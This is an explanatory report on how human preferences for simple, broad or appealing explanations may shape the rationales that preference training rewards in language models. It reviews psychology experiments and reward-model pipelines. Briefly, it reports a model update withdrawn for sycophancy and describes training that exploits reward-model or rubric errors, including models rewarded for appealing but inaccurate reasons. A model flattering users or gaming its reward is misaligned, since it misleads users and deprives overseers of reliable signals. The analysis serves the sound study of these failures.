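# What human explanation preferences predict about the rationales that preference training rewards

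## Rationales, preference training and the difference between appeal and accuracy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons with their answers. Companies train these models partly on judgments about which of two answers is better, and whoever makes the judgment also reads the reasons. Psychologists have studied which explanations people find satisfying, and these are not always the true ones. Their findings may help predict what sort of reasons the training encourages. Few researchers have tested this connection directly, so much of the case for it rests on inference from the psychology.

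Suppose a model gives two replies when asked whether an aeroplane can fly upside down. The first is a plain no, with the explanation that a wing is curved on top, so the air going over it has farther to travel than the air underneath and must move faster to catch up. Faster air has lower pressure, which lifts the wing, so if the wing is turned over, the same effect drags the plane down. The second reply is that some aeroplanes can. A wing gets its lift by pushing air downward, and how much it pushes depends on its shape and the angle at which it meets the air. An inverted wing still produces lift if the pilot holds the nose high enough, though most wings do so less well that way up. Many aircraft could not fly inverted for long in any case, because their fuel and oil systems depend on gravity.

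The neat reply is wrong. Aerobatic pilots fly inverted at air shows, and nothing makes the air above a wing reach the back edge at the same time as the air below. But a rater, meaning a person whose judgments of a model's outputs developers use for training or evaluation, might well pick the neat reply when hurrying through a long queue of such pairs with no background in aerodynamics. It gives a single cause and a firm conclusion, and many people met the argument at school, whereas the other reply says yes with conditions. A careful rater would look the matter up. The hurried rater's choice is a guess about one invented pair, not a measured result.

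### Four terms

A rationale consists of the reasons a model gives a reader for its answer. Its appeal is how satisfying or convincing it seems to the person judging it. It is accurate if its claims about the world are true and support the answer. For example, true remarks about the history of aviation would not be an accurate rationale for answering "yes" to the question of whether a wing works upside down, because they don't support that answer.

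Appeal depends on who is reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. An aerodynamicist would likewise find the story about air catching up with itself unappealing. So when training rewards appeal, it rewards what appeals to the particular people judging, given their knowledge and time.

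The fourth term, faithfulness, concerns the model rather than the world. A rationale is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to its answer. If the model arrived at "yes" only because its training text contained many descriptions of air shows, and the material about angles played no part, the rationale would be true of wings but false about the model. A rationale can also be faithful and still be bad physics, as it would be if the computation behind the "no" actually used the idea of air racing to catch up. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out more generally that a model can give a wrong answer with a faithful explanation, and that a convincing explanation can leave out the factors that produced the answer.

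A rater with enough time and sources can check whether a rationale is accurate, but no one can tell from the text alone whether it is faithful to the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that this process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Herrewijnen and colleagues go further in an opinion paper, arguing that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, which would make any explanation they offer unlikely to be genuine introspection. Even if that argument is wrong, a rater's approval of a rationale can provide some evidence of its accuracy but hardly any of its faithfulness.

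Researchers use these terms loosely. What this report calls appeal is mostly called plausibility, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines as seeming logical and coherent to the audience, whether or not the explanation is correct or reflects the model's reasoning. Many studies measure plausibility by comparing a model's explanation with one that a person wrote, which is not quite the same as measuring how convincing it is. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean how well an output sticks to the user's input, which is unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Many recent models also write a long working text before they reply, which is a rationale only to the extent that the model writes it for a reader.

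### How preference training works

Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), means training a model on judgments of which output is better. Developers adopted it because much of what they want from a model is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, most people can say which of two replies to a worried parent is more helpful, though nobody has a formula for a helpful reply. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

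*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline for preference training, which starts with a model that has been trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on examples of good answers. Developers have this model write two or more replies to a prompt. A judge records which reply is better, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before using them.

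The developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the judges' choices. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, and training adjusts it until the replies that judges preferred get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The reward model can then score replies that no person has read. In the last step, the original model generates new replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the original model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its original version. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Most developers repeat the cycle with new comparisons as the model changes.

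The reward normally applies to the reply as a whole, as Lambert (2026) notes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. If the "no" about the aeroplane wins its comparison, the story about air catching up is rewarded too, even if the rater barely glanced at it. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in an absolute sense, only better than the other options shown, and sometimes every option is wrong. If both replies had been "no", the one with the more attractive argument might have won, and the model would have learned from that.

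The record of a comparison also usually omits the rater's reasons. A rater who chose the "yes" for its sound physics and one who chose it for its friendly tone produce the same data. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, propose having a language model explain why one reply was preferred to the other. They also call these explanations rationales, but this report uses the word for reasons given for an answer, not for a preference.

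### Who does the judging

Many of the judges are paid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company works with data platforms to engage workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material. Such workers follow the developer's instructions, which can be long documents with many corner cases and priorities.

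Ordinary users also judge replies when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies that a chatbot shows side by side. They have no instructions to follow and no duty to check anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of reward. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

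An AI judge is a language model that takes the place of a human rater. It is cheap and fast, and Lambert observes that much of the feedback in "human feedback" now comes from AI, though the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no openly released model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. An AI judge may also pass on its own biases, so its ratings cannot be assumed to match human preferences.

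For some tasks, developers don't need a judge's opinion. A program can compare a model's final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run tests on code the model has written. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such automatic checks wherever possible, partly because a learned reward model is only an approximation and training can exploit its errors. The guide also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

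Automatic checks are better at catching wrong answers than bad reasons. A program that looked only for "yes" would give the untidy reply about the aeroplane the same reward as a reply that said yes because the clouds hold the plane up. Reasons that help the model reach correct answers should improve with this kind of training, but a rationale written afterwards for the reader is not tested unless the developer adds a test. Developers do add other rewards. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, they may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness, and for open-ended tasks many now use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one at a time. Rubrics make the standard more definite, but the judge can still make mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that training still pushes the model to pass the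 rubric as the judge applies it, which can differ from meeting the goal the rubric is meant to represent.

Current laboratories combine all of these. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used rule-based checks or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which judged answers with rubrics to guide it and only a small set of human annotations. In the training run described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), programs checked whether replies followed explicit instructions about format and length, while an AI judge scored the portion of the data labelled "human preference", using an answer from a strong outside model for comparison. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses the name RLHF for a stage with no new human labels, in which an existing, publicly available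 reward model supplies every score.

Preference training is thus a smaller share of post-training than it was in 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the standard recipe that year as a single pipeline built around human comparisons. Several of the 2026 recipes it covers train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then merge them into one. Predictions from human psychology therefore apply most directly where people still compare responses, and to tasks that no program can check. Where an AI judge or a borrowed reward model replaces people, human preferences can influence training only indirectly, through the data used to train that judge or reward model.

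### Why a good explanation can be a fair guide to truth

An explanation's appeal can be evidence that it is accurate. Philosophers and psychologists call a feature that makes an explanation seem good an explanatory virtue. Standard examples are simplicity, here meaning that the explanation invokes few causes, and scope, meaning that it accounts for many of the observed facts. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman coined the phrase "inference to the best explanation" for concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. A detective reasons this way when concluding that the butler did it because nothing else explains the evidence so well. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016), a review of the psychology, describes how this inference lets an explanation's "loveliness" guide judgments of its "likeliness". There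 are good reasons why it sometimes should. Suppose the lights, the fridge and the internet router in a house all stop at once. If a power cut has a one in a hundred chance of happening on a given day, and so does a fault in each device, then three independent faults on the same day have a chance of one in a million, and the single cause is ten thousand times more likely. A more general argument, known as the Bayesian Occam's razor, is that a flexible hypothesis has many versions, which divide its initial probability between them, so each version starts with a lower probability than a rigid rival would.

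A single-cause explanation has less of an advantage if the separate faults in the alternative are common, if one fault tends to cause another, or if the single cause is very rare. The simple account of how a wing works has one cause and explains the familiar fact that planes stay up, but it is false. A rater who relies on simplicity will do well on questions where the simple explanation tends to be true and badly on the rest, and may be unable to tell which kind of question they are rating.

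If raters favour certain kinds of explanation whether or not they are true, preference training should lead models to write more of them, even where the facts call for something else. This prediction holds only if the preference persists when raters have better evidence about the truth, and if it affects their choices between whole replies, which also differ in answer, length and tone. The reward model must then learn the preference from the data. Where appeal and accuracy go together, training would improve both, so the size of the problem depends on how often they diverge and how raters respond when they do.

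## Experiments on simple explanations

Psychologists usually study the preference for simple explanations by asking people to diagnose invented diseases. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being doctors on the planet Zorg, treating an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. The students read that Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels, and nothing else is known to cause either symptom. They then picked the "most satisfying" explanation from a list. In practice, they chose between Tritchet's syndrome alone and the other two diseases together.

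Nobody has prior knowledge of minttels, so the students' choice can depend only on the form of the explanations and any numbers the experimenter supplies. The question did not use the word "likely" because it would have suggested which standard to apply.

### One disease or two

Experiment 1 had 48 participants. One group read the story above, with no information about how common the diseases were, and 96% of them chose the single disease. The other group chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, one affecting 50 of the planet's 750 aliens and the other affecting 73, and 92% of this group chose the more common disease.

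The 96% of students who chose the single disease were not necessarily biased, because one disease is more likely than two if all three are equally rare. When explaining their choice, 39% of them said a single disease was more probable, another 39% said it was enough to account for the symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity.

The 144 students in Experiment 2 therefore learned how many aliens had each disease. The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50 of the 750, but the figures for the other two varied across eight versions of the story, each read by 18 students. In one version, those two diseases affected 268 and 280 aliens. If they occur independently, about 100 aliens have both (268 × 280 / 750), so the pair is twice as likely as the single disease. The students had to do this calculation themselves. Across all eight versions, 71% chose the single disease.

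In Experiment 3, another 108 students learned the frequencies by watching a computer show 75 aliens tested for each disease, a few at a time, without ever giving a total. This time 63% chose the single disease. The table gives the share who did so at the ratios for which the paper reports it.

| Which explanation was likelier | Chose the single disease, Experiment 2 | Chose the single disease, Experiment 3 |
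|---|---|---|
| Single disease, 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| Pair, 10 to 9 | 89% | 59% |
| Pair, 3 to 2 | 61% | not tested |
| Pair, 2 to 1 | 67% | 56% |
| Pair, 10 to 1 | 39% | 41% |

Each figure is based on 18 people in Experiment 2 and 27 in Experiment 3, so small differences between rows mean little. The overall pattern is clear enough, though. Students paid attention to probability, but many of them still chose the single disease when it was the less likely explanation.

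### The 4 to 1 estimate

To measure how strongly simplicity influenced the choices, Lombrozo compared the students with an idealised group whose choices match the probabilities. If one explanation is twice as likely as the other, two thirds of this group choose it. In Experiment 2, the students' support for the single disease fell about as fast as the idealised group's would have, but it started higher. They chose as if, before taking the disease figures into account, they had believed the single disease was about four times as probable as the pair, which corresponds to a prior probability of 79%.

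For example, in the version where the pair was twice as likely, dividing the starting odds of 4 to 1 for the single disease by 2 gives odds of 2 to 1. About two thirds of the students should therefore choose the single disease, and 67% did.

The estimate is fairly rough, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. The equivalent prior in Experiment 3 was 68%, or about 2 to 1. Some students in Experiment 2 also seem to have misread the story, taking "never causes purple spots" to mean that a disease prevents them. Excluding these students lowers the prior to 76%. Because each student chose only once, it is unclear from the data whether everyone leaned mildly towards simplicity or some people leaned heavily and the rest not at all. Anyone using the figure to estimate how much training would reward simple rationales has to assume one or the other.

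Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, write that participants changed their preferences only when the complex explanation was at least ten times more probable. But ten to one was the most extreme ratio in the experiment, and 61% of students chose the complex explanation at that ratio. The fitted curve reaches 50% at about five to one.

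The ten-to-one version is also a slightly odd test. For the pair to be so likely, each of its two diseases had to affect more than 80% of the aliens in the story. Some students may have felt that such common conditions, however many there are, don't explain much about one patient.

### Memory and explicit probabilities

After choosing an explanation, the students in Experiment 3 estimated what percentage of the population had each disease. About 7% actually had the single disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%. When the pair was ten times as likely, the averages were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the two combined were. The groups did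 not differ in their estimates for the other diseases.

Lombrozo argues that students' choice of explanation distorted their memory of how common the diseases were. If some students had overestimated the single disease from the start, they should have done so in every version of the story, yet the gap appeared only where that disease was improbable. The argument is weaker than it looks, because at fifteen to one only one student chose the pair, leaving almost no comparison group. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, later tested this more directly by varying whether people explained the symptoms before or after estimating the frequencies. They too concluded that committing to a simpler but less likely explanation distorts memory for what people have seen.

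Experiment 4 used the version in which the pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease. One group of students also read how many aliens had each combination of diseases, so they could see without multiplying that 73 had the relevant pair and 50 had the single disease. Only 17% of them chose the single disease, compared with 61% in Experiment 2. A second group got no extra numbers but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one. In that group, 46% still chose the single disease, which is not a statistically significant drop.

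Stating the probabilities therefore had a larger effect than changing the question. In the "most likely" group, students who chose the single disease were also more likely to get a similar probability problem wrong, so some of them may have struggled with the arithmetic. In Experiment 2, however, most students could solve such a problem, and whether they solved it was only weakly related to which explanation they chose.

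### Which causes people count

In her early experiments, Lombrozo measured an explanation's simplicity by counting every cause it mentions. Pacer and Lombrozo found that people seem to count only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. In one version of their story, Treda's symptoms required two diseases. Participants could say that the two had arisen independently, or that a third disease had caused them both. 83% of participants preferred the second explanation, which names three diseases but leaves only one unexplained.

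In another version, one disease had caused another, which had caused the symptoms, so the extra disease only lengthened the causal chain. Both explanations then had a single unexplained cause, and people divided almost evenly, with 44% choosing the longer chain, though only 36 people took part. In a larger experiment, 291 participants saw how often the diseases occurred together and again preferred the explanation with one unexplained cause. The strength of this preference corresponded to a prior of 69%, close to the earlier estimates.

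If raters count causes in the same way, a long rationale can still benefit from looking simple. Suppose a user asks why a company's sales, staff morale and share price all fell in one year. An answer that traces all three to one bad merger through a dozen intermediate steps would be simpler in this sense than a shorter answer that lists three unrelated causes.

### Explanations of real events

People seem to prefer explanations of real events that cite more causes. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected 24 answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations, and had 235 participants each rate one of them. Answers that cited more separate causes got better ratings, even after the researchers accounted for how much each answer explained. But the better-rated answers also tended to be longer and better written, so the researchers ran a follow-up experiment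 in which 90 people rated answers to six questions.

One question was why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy. Some participants read that ethnic minorities and rural families were exempt. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third group read both answers joined. Lim and Oppenheimer report that people preferred the explanations with more reasons and more detail. On all six questions, the joined answer scored higher than the average of its two parts, and 75 of the 90 participants gave the joined answers higher ratings overall. Joining two answers also makes the text longer, so even this experiment cannot fully separate the number of causes from the amount of detail.

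The participants may well have been right to prefer the longer answers. The reasons given for China's population are compatible, and each might account for part of the outcome, so an answer that omits some of them is incomplete. The two explanations on Zorg are rivals, because either would be enough to produce both symptoms, and a doctor who accepts one doesn't need the other.

But an extra cause can be false. One answer about China cited a falling death rate, when the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Zemla and colleagues suggest that when people are not deciding whether a cause is real, they may assume it is and judge whether the causes together make the outcome seem inevitable. If raters do the same, a model could make a rationale more appealing by adding plausible causes without checking them.

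### Attempts to reconcile the results

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, an idea they call complexity matching. In their first study, 286 people read short stories, such as one about a university having a great year. Some versions mentioned one success and others three. People expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when there were three (an average rating of 5.59 on a nine-point scale) than when there was one (4.95). In another study, 253 people made the same kind of rating for stories whose two details were both good, both bad or mixed, and they expected the mixed stories to need more complex explanations.

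These studies measured what people expected to find satisfying. When 201 people wrote their own explanations, they used more words for the stories with three details, about 31 compared with 26, and independent readers judged those explanations more complex. But the writers gave nearly the same number of causes in both cases, 1.29 and 1.26 on average.

Only one of the four studies asked people how satisfied they were with a finished explanation. Its 523 participants read explanations from the previous study. Independent readers had rated the complexity of these explanations. For each point of complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points when the story had three details and by 0.24 points when it had one. The difference fits complexity matching, but people liked the more complex explanations better even for the simpler stories. Nearly all of the explanations gave one or two causes, and the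 complex ones mainly went into more depth, so the study is better evidence about detail than about the number of causes.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue instead, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, that people assume an explanation with fewer causes is more probable before considering the evidence, and that one with more causes fits the evidence better. Suppose a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold is more common than an allergy and a stomach virus together, but the pair fits the symptoms better because a cold doesn't usually cause both. On Zorg the diseases always cause their symptoms, so the simple and complex explanations both fit perfectly, and the simple one keeps its advantage of seeming more probable to begin with. As this account predicts, the preference for simple explanations was weaker when causes worked only some of the time.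 It was also weaker for social events than for physical ones, perhaps because people expect social events to have many causes.

In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo found both preferences in one study of 544 adults. The preference for a single cause was strongest when people had two separate effects to explain, like Treda's two symptoms. It was modest when there was one effect and the alternative was two causes that could produce it only together. When either cause could have produced the effect alone, people preferred the explanation that cited both.

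This explains the conflict better than complexity matching does, because changing how the causes relate to the effects was enough to reverse the preference. It also suggests why people judge explanations of population growth differently from diagnoses on Zorg, although the study did not use real events. When participants learned that the causes in the two explanations were equally common and equally reliable, the preference for simplicity weakened and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed. So each preference probably comes partly from guesses about how common and reliable the causes are, which the stories left out.

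### Why fewer causes appeal

Researchers still disagree about why people prefer fewer causes in stories like Treda's. If people rely on simplicity only because they lack information about probability, giving raters that information should remove most of the preference. The preference would be harder to remove if people like simplicity for its own sake.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found evidence of both. In their first study, 233 adults rated the single disease and the pair on 100-point scales. Some rated how probable each explanation was, and others rated how satisfying it was. Participants then estimated how common the single disease and the pair would be among aliens in general, and how likely each would be to cause the symptoms. They gave the single disease higher estimates on both questions, which suggests that they used simplicity to guess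 the missing probabilities. After the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the single disease still scored about 28 points higher for both probability and satisfaction.

A second study presented those estimates as facts to 233 new participants. The adjusted advantage for the single disease fell to 13 points among people judging probability. Among those judging satisfaction, it was still 24 points, not significantly lower than before. When the explanations were easier to evaluate, simplicity had somewhat less effect on how probable people judged them to be, but its effect on how satisfying people found them barely changed.

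This seems to conflict with Lombrozo's Experiment 4, but the tasks differed. In Experiment 4, explicit numbers led most students to reject the single-disease explanation, even though the question was about satisfaction. The students could see directly that more aliens had the pair of diseases, and they had to choose one explanation. In the later study, people scored each explanation separately and had to combine two figures to work out its probability. Raters who compare a model's answers also usually have to choose, but they rarely have such clear numbers.

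Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison think the preference for simplicity is not specific to explanations. Their paper reports seven experiments with 2,820 participants, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*. Rost quotes one example in *BRAIN LESSONS*, a blog post for trial lawyers, in which Gozo flies turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. Some participants chose the more appealing explanation of why a fly was purple, while others chose the more appealing way to turn a fly purple. Both groups favoured the single cause when the story gave no statistics.

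The researchers conclude that people like to achieve goals efficiently, and that explaining an outcome is one such goal. When they added figures for how common or reliable the causes were, the preference for simple causes often shrank and reversed, again in both tasks. In one story, one molecule made a rock both purple and rough 65% of the time, while two other molecules each produced one of the changes 90% of the time. If those two act independently, they produce both changes 81% of the time, and Rost reports that people were more willing to choose the pair in cases like this. The similarity between the tasks supports the efficiency account but does not prove it, because someone could have separate reasons for favouring the more reliable method for making a rock purple and the more probable explanation of its colour.

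An explanation can be efficient in that it uses few causes to get a result, which is different from saving mental effort. The preprint *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* tested with 766 participants whether people use simplicity as a mental shortcut. Participants relied on simplicity more when they aimed to judge accurately than when they aimed to judge efficiently, and those who used it gave slower but more accurate judgments. They usually combined it with information about probability. So it would be wrong to assume that only careless or hurried raters respond to simplicity.

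Some of the preference for simple explanations may come from ignoring the causes that an explanation implies are absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, point out that if a patient has only disease A, then diseases B and C are absent. Suppose each disease affects 80% of the population, independently of the others. The chance of having A but neither B nor C is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The chance of having B and C but not A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, which is four times as high. Someone who ignores the absent diseases would compare 80% for A with 64% for B and C, and pick A, the less likely explanation. In three studies with 982 participants, people tended to ignore absences even when the explanations stated them. They did so less when the story made the absences matter to the outcome.

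Another preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, poses the most serious challenge to this line of research. Its studies sometimes found the usual bias, but the bias disappeared when the researchers made the description of the complex explanation easier to take in, and also after people had seen several similar stories. Neither change altered the number of causes. The preprint suggests that people prefer explanations that are easy to process, and that they favour two-cause explanations less because experimenters describe them in ways that are harder to follow. It also found no bias towards simplicity in people's estimates of how common the causes were. Mathematical errors pushed those estimates the other way, which contradicts both the 2022 result and the original interpretation of the 4 to 1 figure.

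The number of causes in a model's rationale doesn't determine how easy it is to read, since one cause can take a paragraph of jargon to describe and three can fit into three plain sentences. If raters respond to the number of causes, training would push models to leave out real ones. If raters respond to ease of reading, training would push models to write more clearly. That wouldn't reduce accuracy as long as the true explanation can be made as clear as the false one, but this is often impossible in the time a reader will give it, as with the two accounts of how a wing produces lift. The preprint's results are a good reason not to treat the number of causes as the established source of the preference, but they don't rule it out for every kind of explanation.

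### From invented diseases to long answers

With stories about invented diseases, unlike with real preference data, the experimenter knows which explanation is more probable and can change one thing at a time. Experiments using these stories show that many people will choose a less probable explanation with fewer causes, even when they have the figures needed to compare it with the alternative. We can't infer from these experiments how often this happens when people rate a chatbot's answers.

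In the stories, every stated fact is true and there are no other possible causes. A rater reading a model's answer has no such guarantee, but often knows something about the subject, which may help. In experiments with 1,312 participants, the preprint *The Allure of Simplicity* found that labelling an explanation "simplest" could lead people to choose it more often than the probabilities justified. People resisted the label better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. Raters may therefore be most susceptible on technical questions outside their own field, where they are also least able to spot a mistake.

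Practice could weaken the bias too. Most of the students in these experiments saw one story, while a paid rater may judge hundreds of answers. In an earlier study that Lombrozo describes, 20 computer science graduates saw the same medical problem with several different sets of probabilities, and most followed the probabilities. The repetition probably helped them see what mattered. A rater who switches between tax law, recipes and code bugs gets less of that help.

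Length is another reason the 4 to 1 figure can't be assumed to apply to model replies. "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" is a complete explanation in four words, but a model's reply may run to several paragraphs, and its rationale may be only a small part of what the rater is judging.

Whether raters favour fewer or more causes should also depend on the question. Suppose a user reports that a laptop is slow and its fan is loud. The experiments with rival diagnoses suggest that raters will tend to favour an answer that blames one fault over one that blames two unrelated faults, even if the two together are more probable than the one. If the user asks why the Roman Empire fell, the experiments with real events suggest that raters will favour the answer with more causes. Training on both sets of ratings could teach a model to give too few causes for the laptop's problems and too many for Rome's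 fall.

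## Experiments on broad explanations and explanations by purpose

Psychologists have also studied scope, the number of observed facts that an explanation accounts for, because an explanation with a single cause is not much use if it leaves most of the facts unexplained. In 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who felt sick and tired and had gained weight. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* lists the experiment's possible explanations. Three covered one symptom each: a stomach virus for the nausea, mononucleosis for the tiredness and a lack of exercise for the weight gain. A fourth combined these three causes. Participants preferred the fifth, pregnancy, which would account for all three symptoms.

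Pregnancy and the three-part combination explain the same symptoms, so the choice between them depends on how many causes each involves. Scope matters only when pregnancy competes with something like the virus, which explains only the nausea. But then pregnancy is probably also the more likely explanation. Suppose pregnancy always causes all three symptoms, while unrelated causes make one woman in ten gain weight and one in ten tired. If a virus caused the nausea, the other two symptoms are a coincidence with a probability of one in a hundred. The virus would have to be a hundred times as common as pregnancy to be an equally likely explanation.

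Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, counts the pregnancy result among the evidence that people's preferences follow sound principles. That result can't show that people like breadth for its own sake, because testing this requires a broad explanation that is less probable than a narrow one, like the single disease in Lombrozo's stories about Zorg. *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power* describes another experiment, in which Preston and Epley found that people judged a hypothesis more valuable if it would explain a wide range of observations. But a hypothesis can be valuable without being probable, so this result also doesn't settle whether people like breadth for its own sake.

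In *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) varied scope and the number of causes in the same experiment. Students at Nagoya University acted as doctors and estimated, from 0 to 100%, how likely each of four patients was to have a suggested disease or pair of diseases. For each patient, they read a story that included how common the disease or pair was and which symptoms it caused. Among the 89 students who compared wide scope with narrow, scope accounted for about 20% of the variation in the estimates, and the number of causes for less than 1%.

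This doesn't prove that scope matters more to people in general. People prefer fewer causes partly because of guesses about how common the causes are, and these students had no need to guess. Shimojo and colleagues think this is why simplicity had no effect. In a second experiment, students first read neutral definitions of simplicity and scope. The number of causes then had a small effect in two of the three versions, but its effect in the other did not reach statistical significance. If raters respond in the same way, instructions that merely mention simplicity could lead them to give it more weight.

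### Effects nobody has checked

An explanation's latent scope is the number of further effects it implies that nobody has checked. People often prefer explanations that imply fewer such effects. *The latent scope bias* (Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a murder and two suspects, Plum and Mustard. If Plum did it, there will be a dent in the candlestick, mud on the carpet and a file missing from the library. If Mustard did it, there will be a dent and mud, but the file will still be there. When the candlestick is dented and nobody has checked the carpet or the library, people tend to suspect Mustard.

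Suppose Plum and Mustard were equally likely to be guilty before anyone saw the candlestick. In 100 such cases, each is guilty in 50, and the candlestick is dented in all 100, so the dent doesn't help us choose between them. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if one suspect is guilty than if the other is. Here that is 1 × 1, so the odds stay even.

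Looking for the file would settle the question. It would be missing in 50 of the 100 cases, proving Plum guilty, and present in the other 50, proving Mustard guilty. Until someone looks, each suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty. Someone who already favours Mustard is in effect counting the file as present without checking, which breaks the laws of probability.

Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil proposed in 2016 that people fill in the missing evidence with a guess. Files seldom go missing, so people assume that this one is still in the library, which would clear Plum. They are wrong to use the general rate, because once we know that one of these two equally likely suspects did it, the chance that the file is missing is 50%, however rare such thefts are elsewhere. In support of this account, the researchers found in several experiments that people preferred the explanation with fewer unchecked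 effects only when those effects were rare.

In one study on Khemlani and colleagues' list, four- and five-year-olds who watched a toy machine with part of its workings hidden also favoured the cause that implied fewer unseen effects.

### A bias or a reasonable guess

Stephan argues that much of this apparent bias is good sense. In one standard problem, half the men in a tribe are hunters, who carry spears, and half are spear fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a man with a spear, but you don't know whether he has a net. Most people say he is a hunter. But a net is about as easy to see as a spear, so a participant might reasonably suppose that you would have noticed if he had one.

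In experiments with 2,200 participants, Stephan varied how easily someone would have noticed the missing feature. When participants answered on a scale that let them call the two explanations equally likely, they favoured the narrower one only if the feature was easy to spot. Many earlier experiments had made people choose one explanation, so nobody could give the correct answer, that both were equally likely. Stephan found a large bias towards the narrower explanation with that format and a weak one, or none, with the scale. Only a minority of participants seemed to reason badly.

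In stories about illness, the bias was also stronger when Stephan asked which explanation was more satisfying rather than which was more probable. Some participants may have understood "satisfying" as asking which illness would be better to have, and so chosen the one with fewer symptoms.

Khemlani and colleagues replied with a count of 35 earlier studies, seven of Stephan's and two new ones, and concluded that the bias is "both robust and replicable". The count is less decisive than it sounds, because nearly all of the earlier studies involved at least one of the reply's four authors, and a count doesn't measure how large the effect is. By the reply's own list, only two of Stephan's seven studies found the preference without some restriction, such as the missing feature having to be rare or easy to spot.

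The new studies are better evidence. Khemlani and colleagues described a patient with some confirmed symptoms and some unconfirmed ones, and let participants type any explanation they liked. When participants were asked for the most satisfying explanation, 55% of responses named the disease with fewer unconfirmed symptoms, 8% named the other disease, and 37% were noncommittal. The noncommittal answer was correct. When participants were asked for the most likely explanation, the figures were 62%, 6% and 32%. So the bias doesn't depend on a forced choice or on the word "satisfying". But the stories didn't include a reason why the symptoms were unconfirmed, and participants may have taken them to be absent.

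An experiment by Shimojo and colleagues that is not on Khemlani's list helps answer this objection. The researchers told 66 students that the doctor lacked the equipment to test for the second symptom, so the missing result was no evidence that the symptom was absent. The students still gave markedly lower estimates for diseases that implied an untested symptom. Shimojo and colleagues treat these estimates as normatively correct, but by the reasoning about Plum and Mustard, a symptom that nobody could test for should have made no difference.

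Many people therefore seem to have this preference, even if it is weaker than the early experiments suggested. It also qualifies the idea that people like broad explanations. They like an explanation to account for what they know has happened, but are wary when it implies other things that nobody has confirmed.

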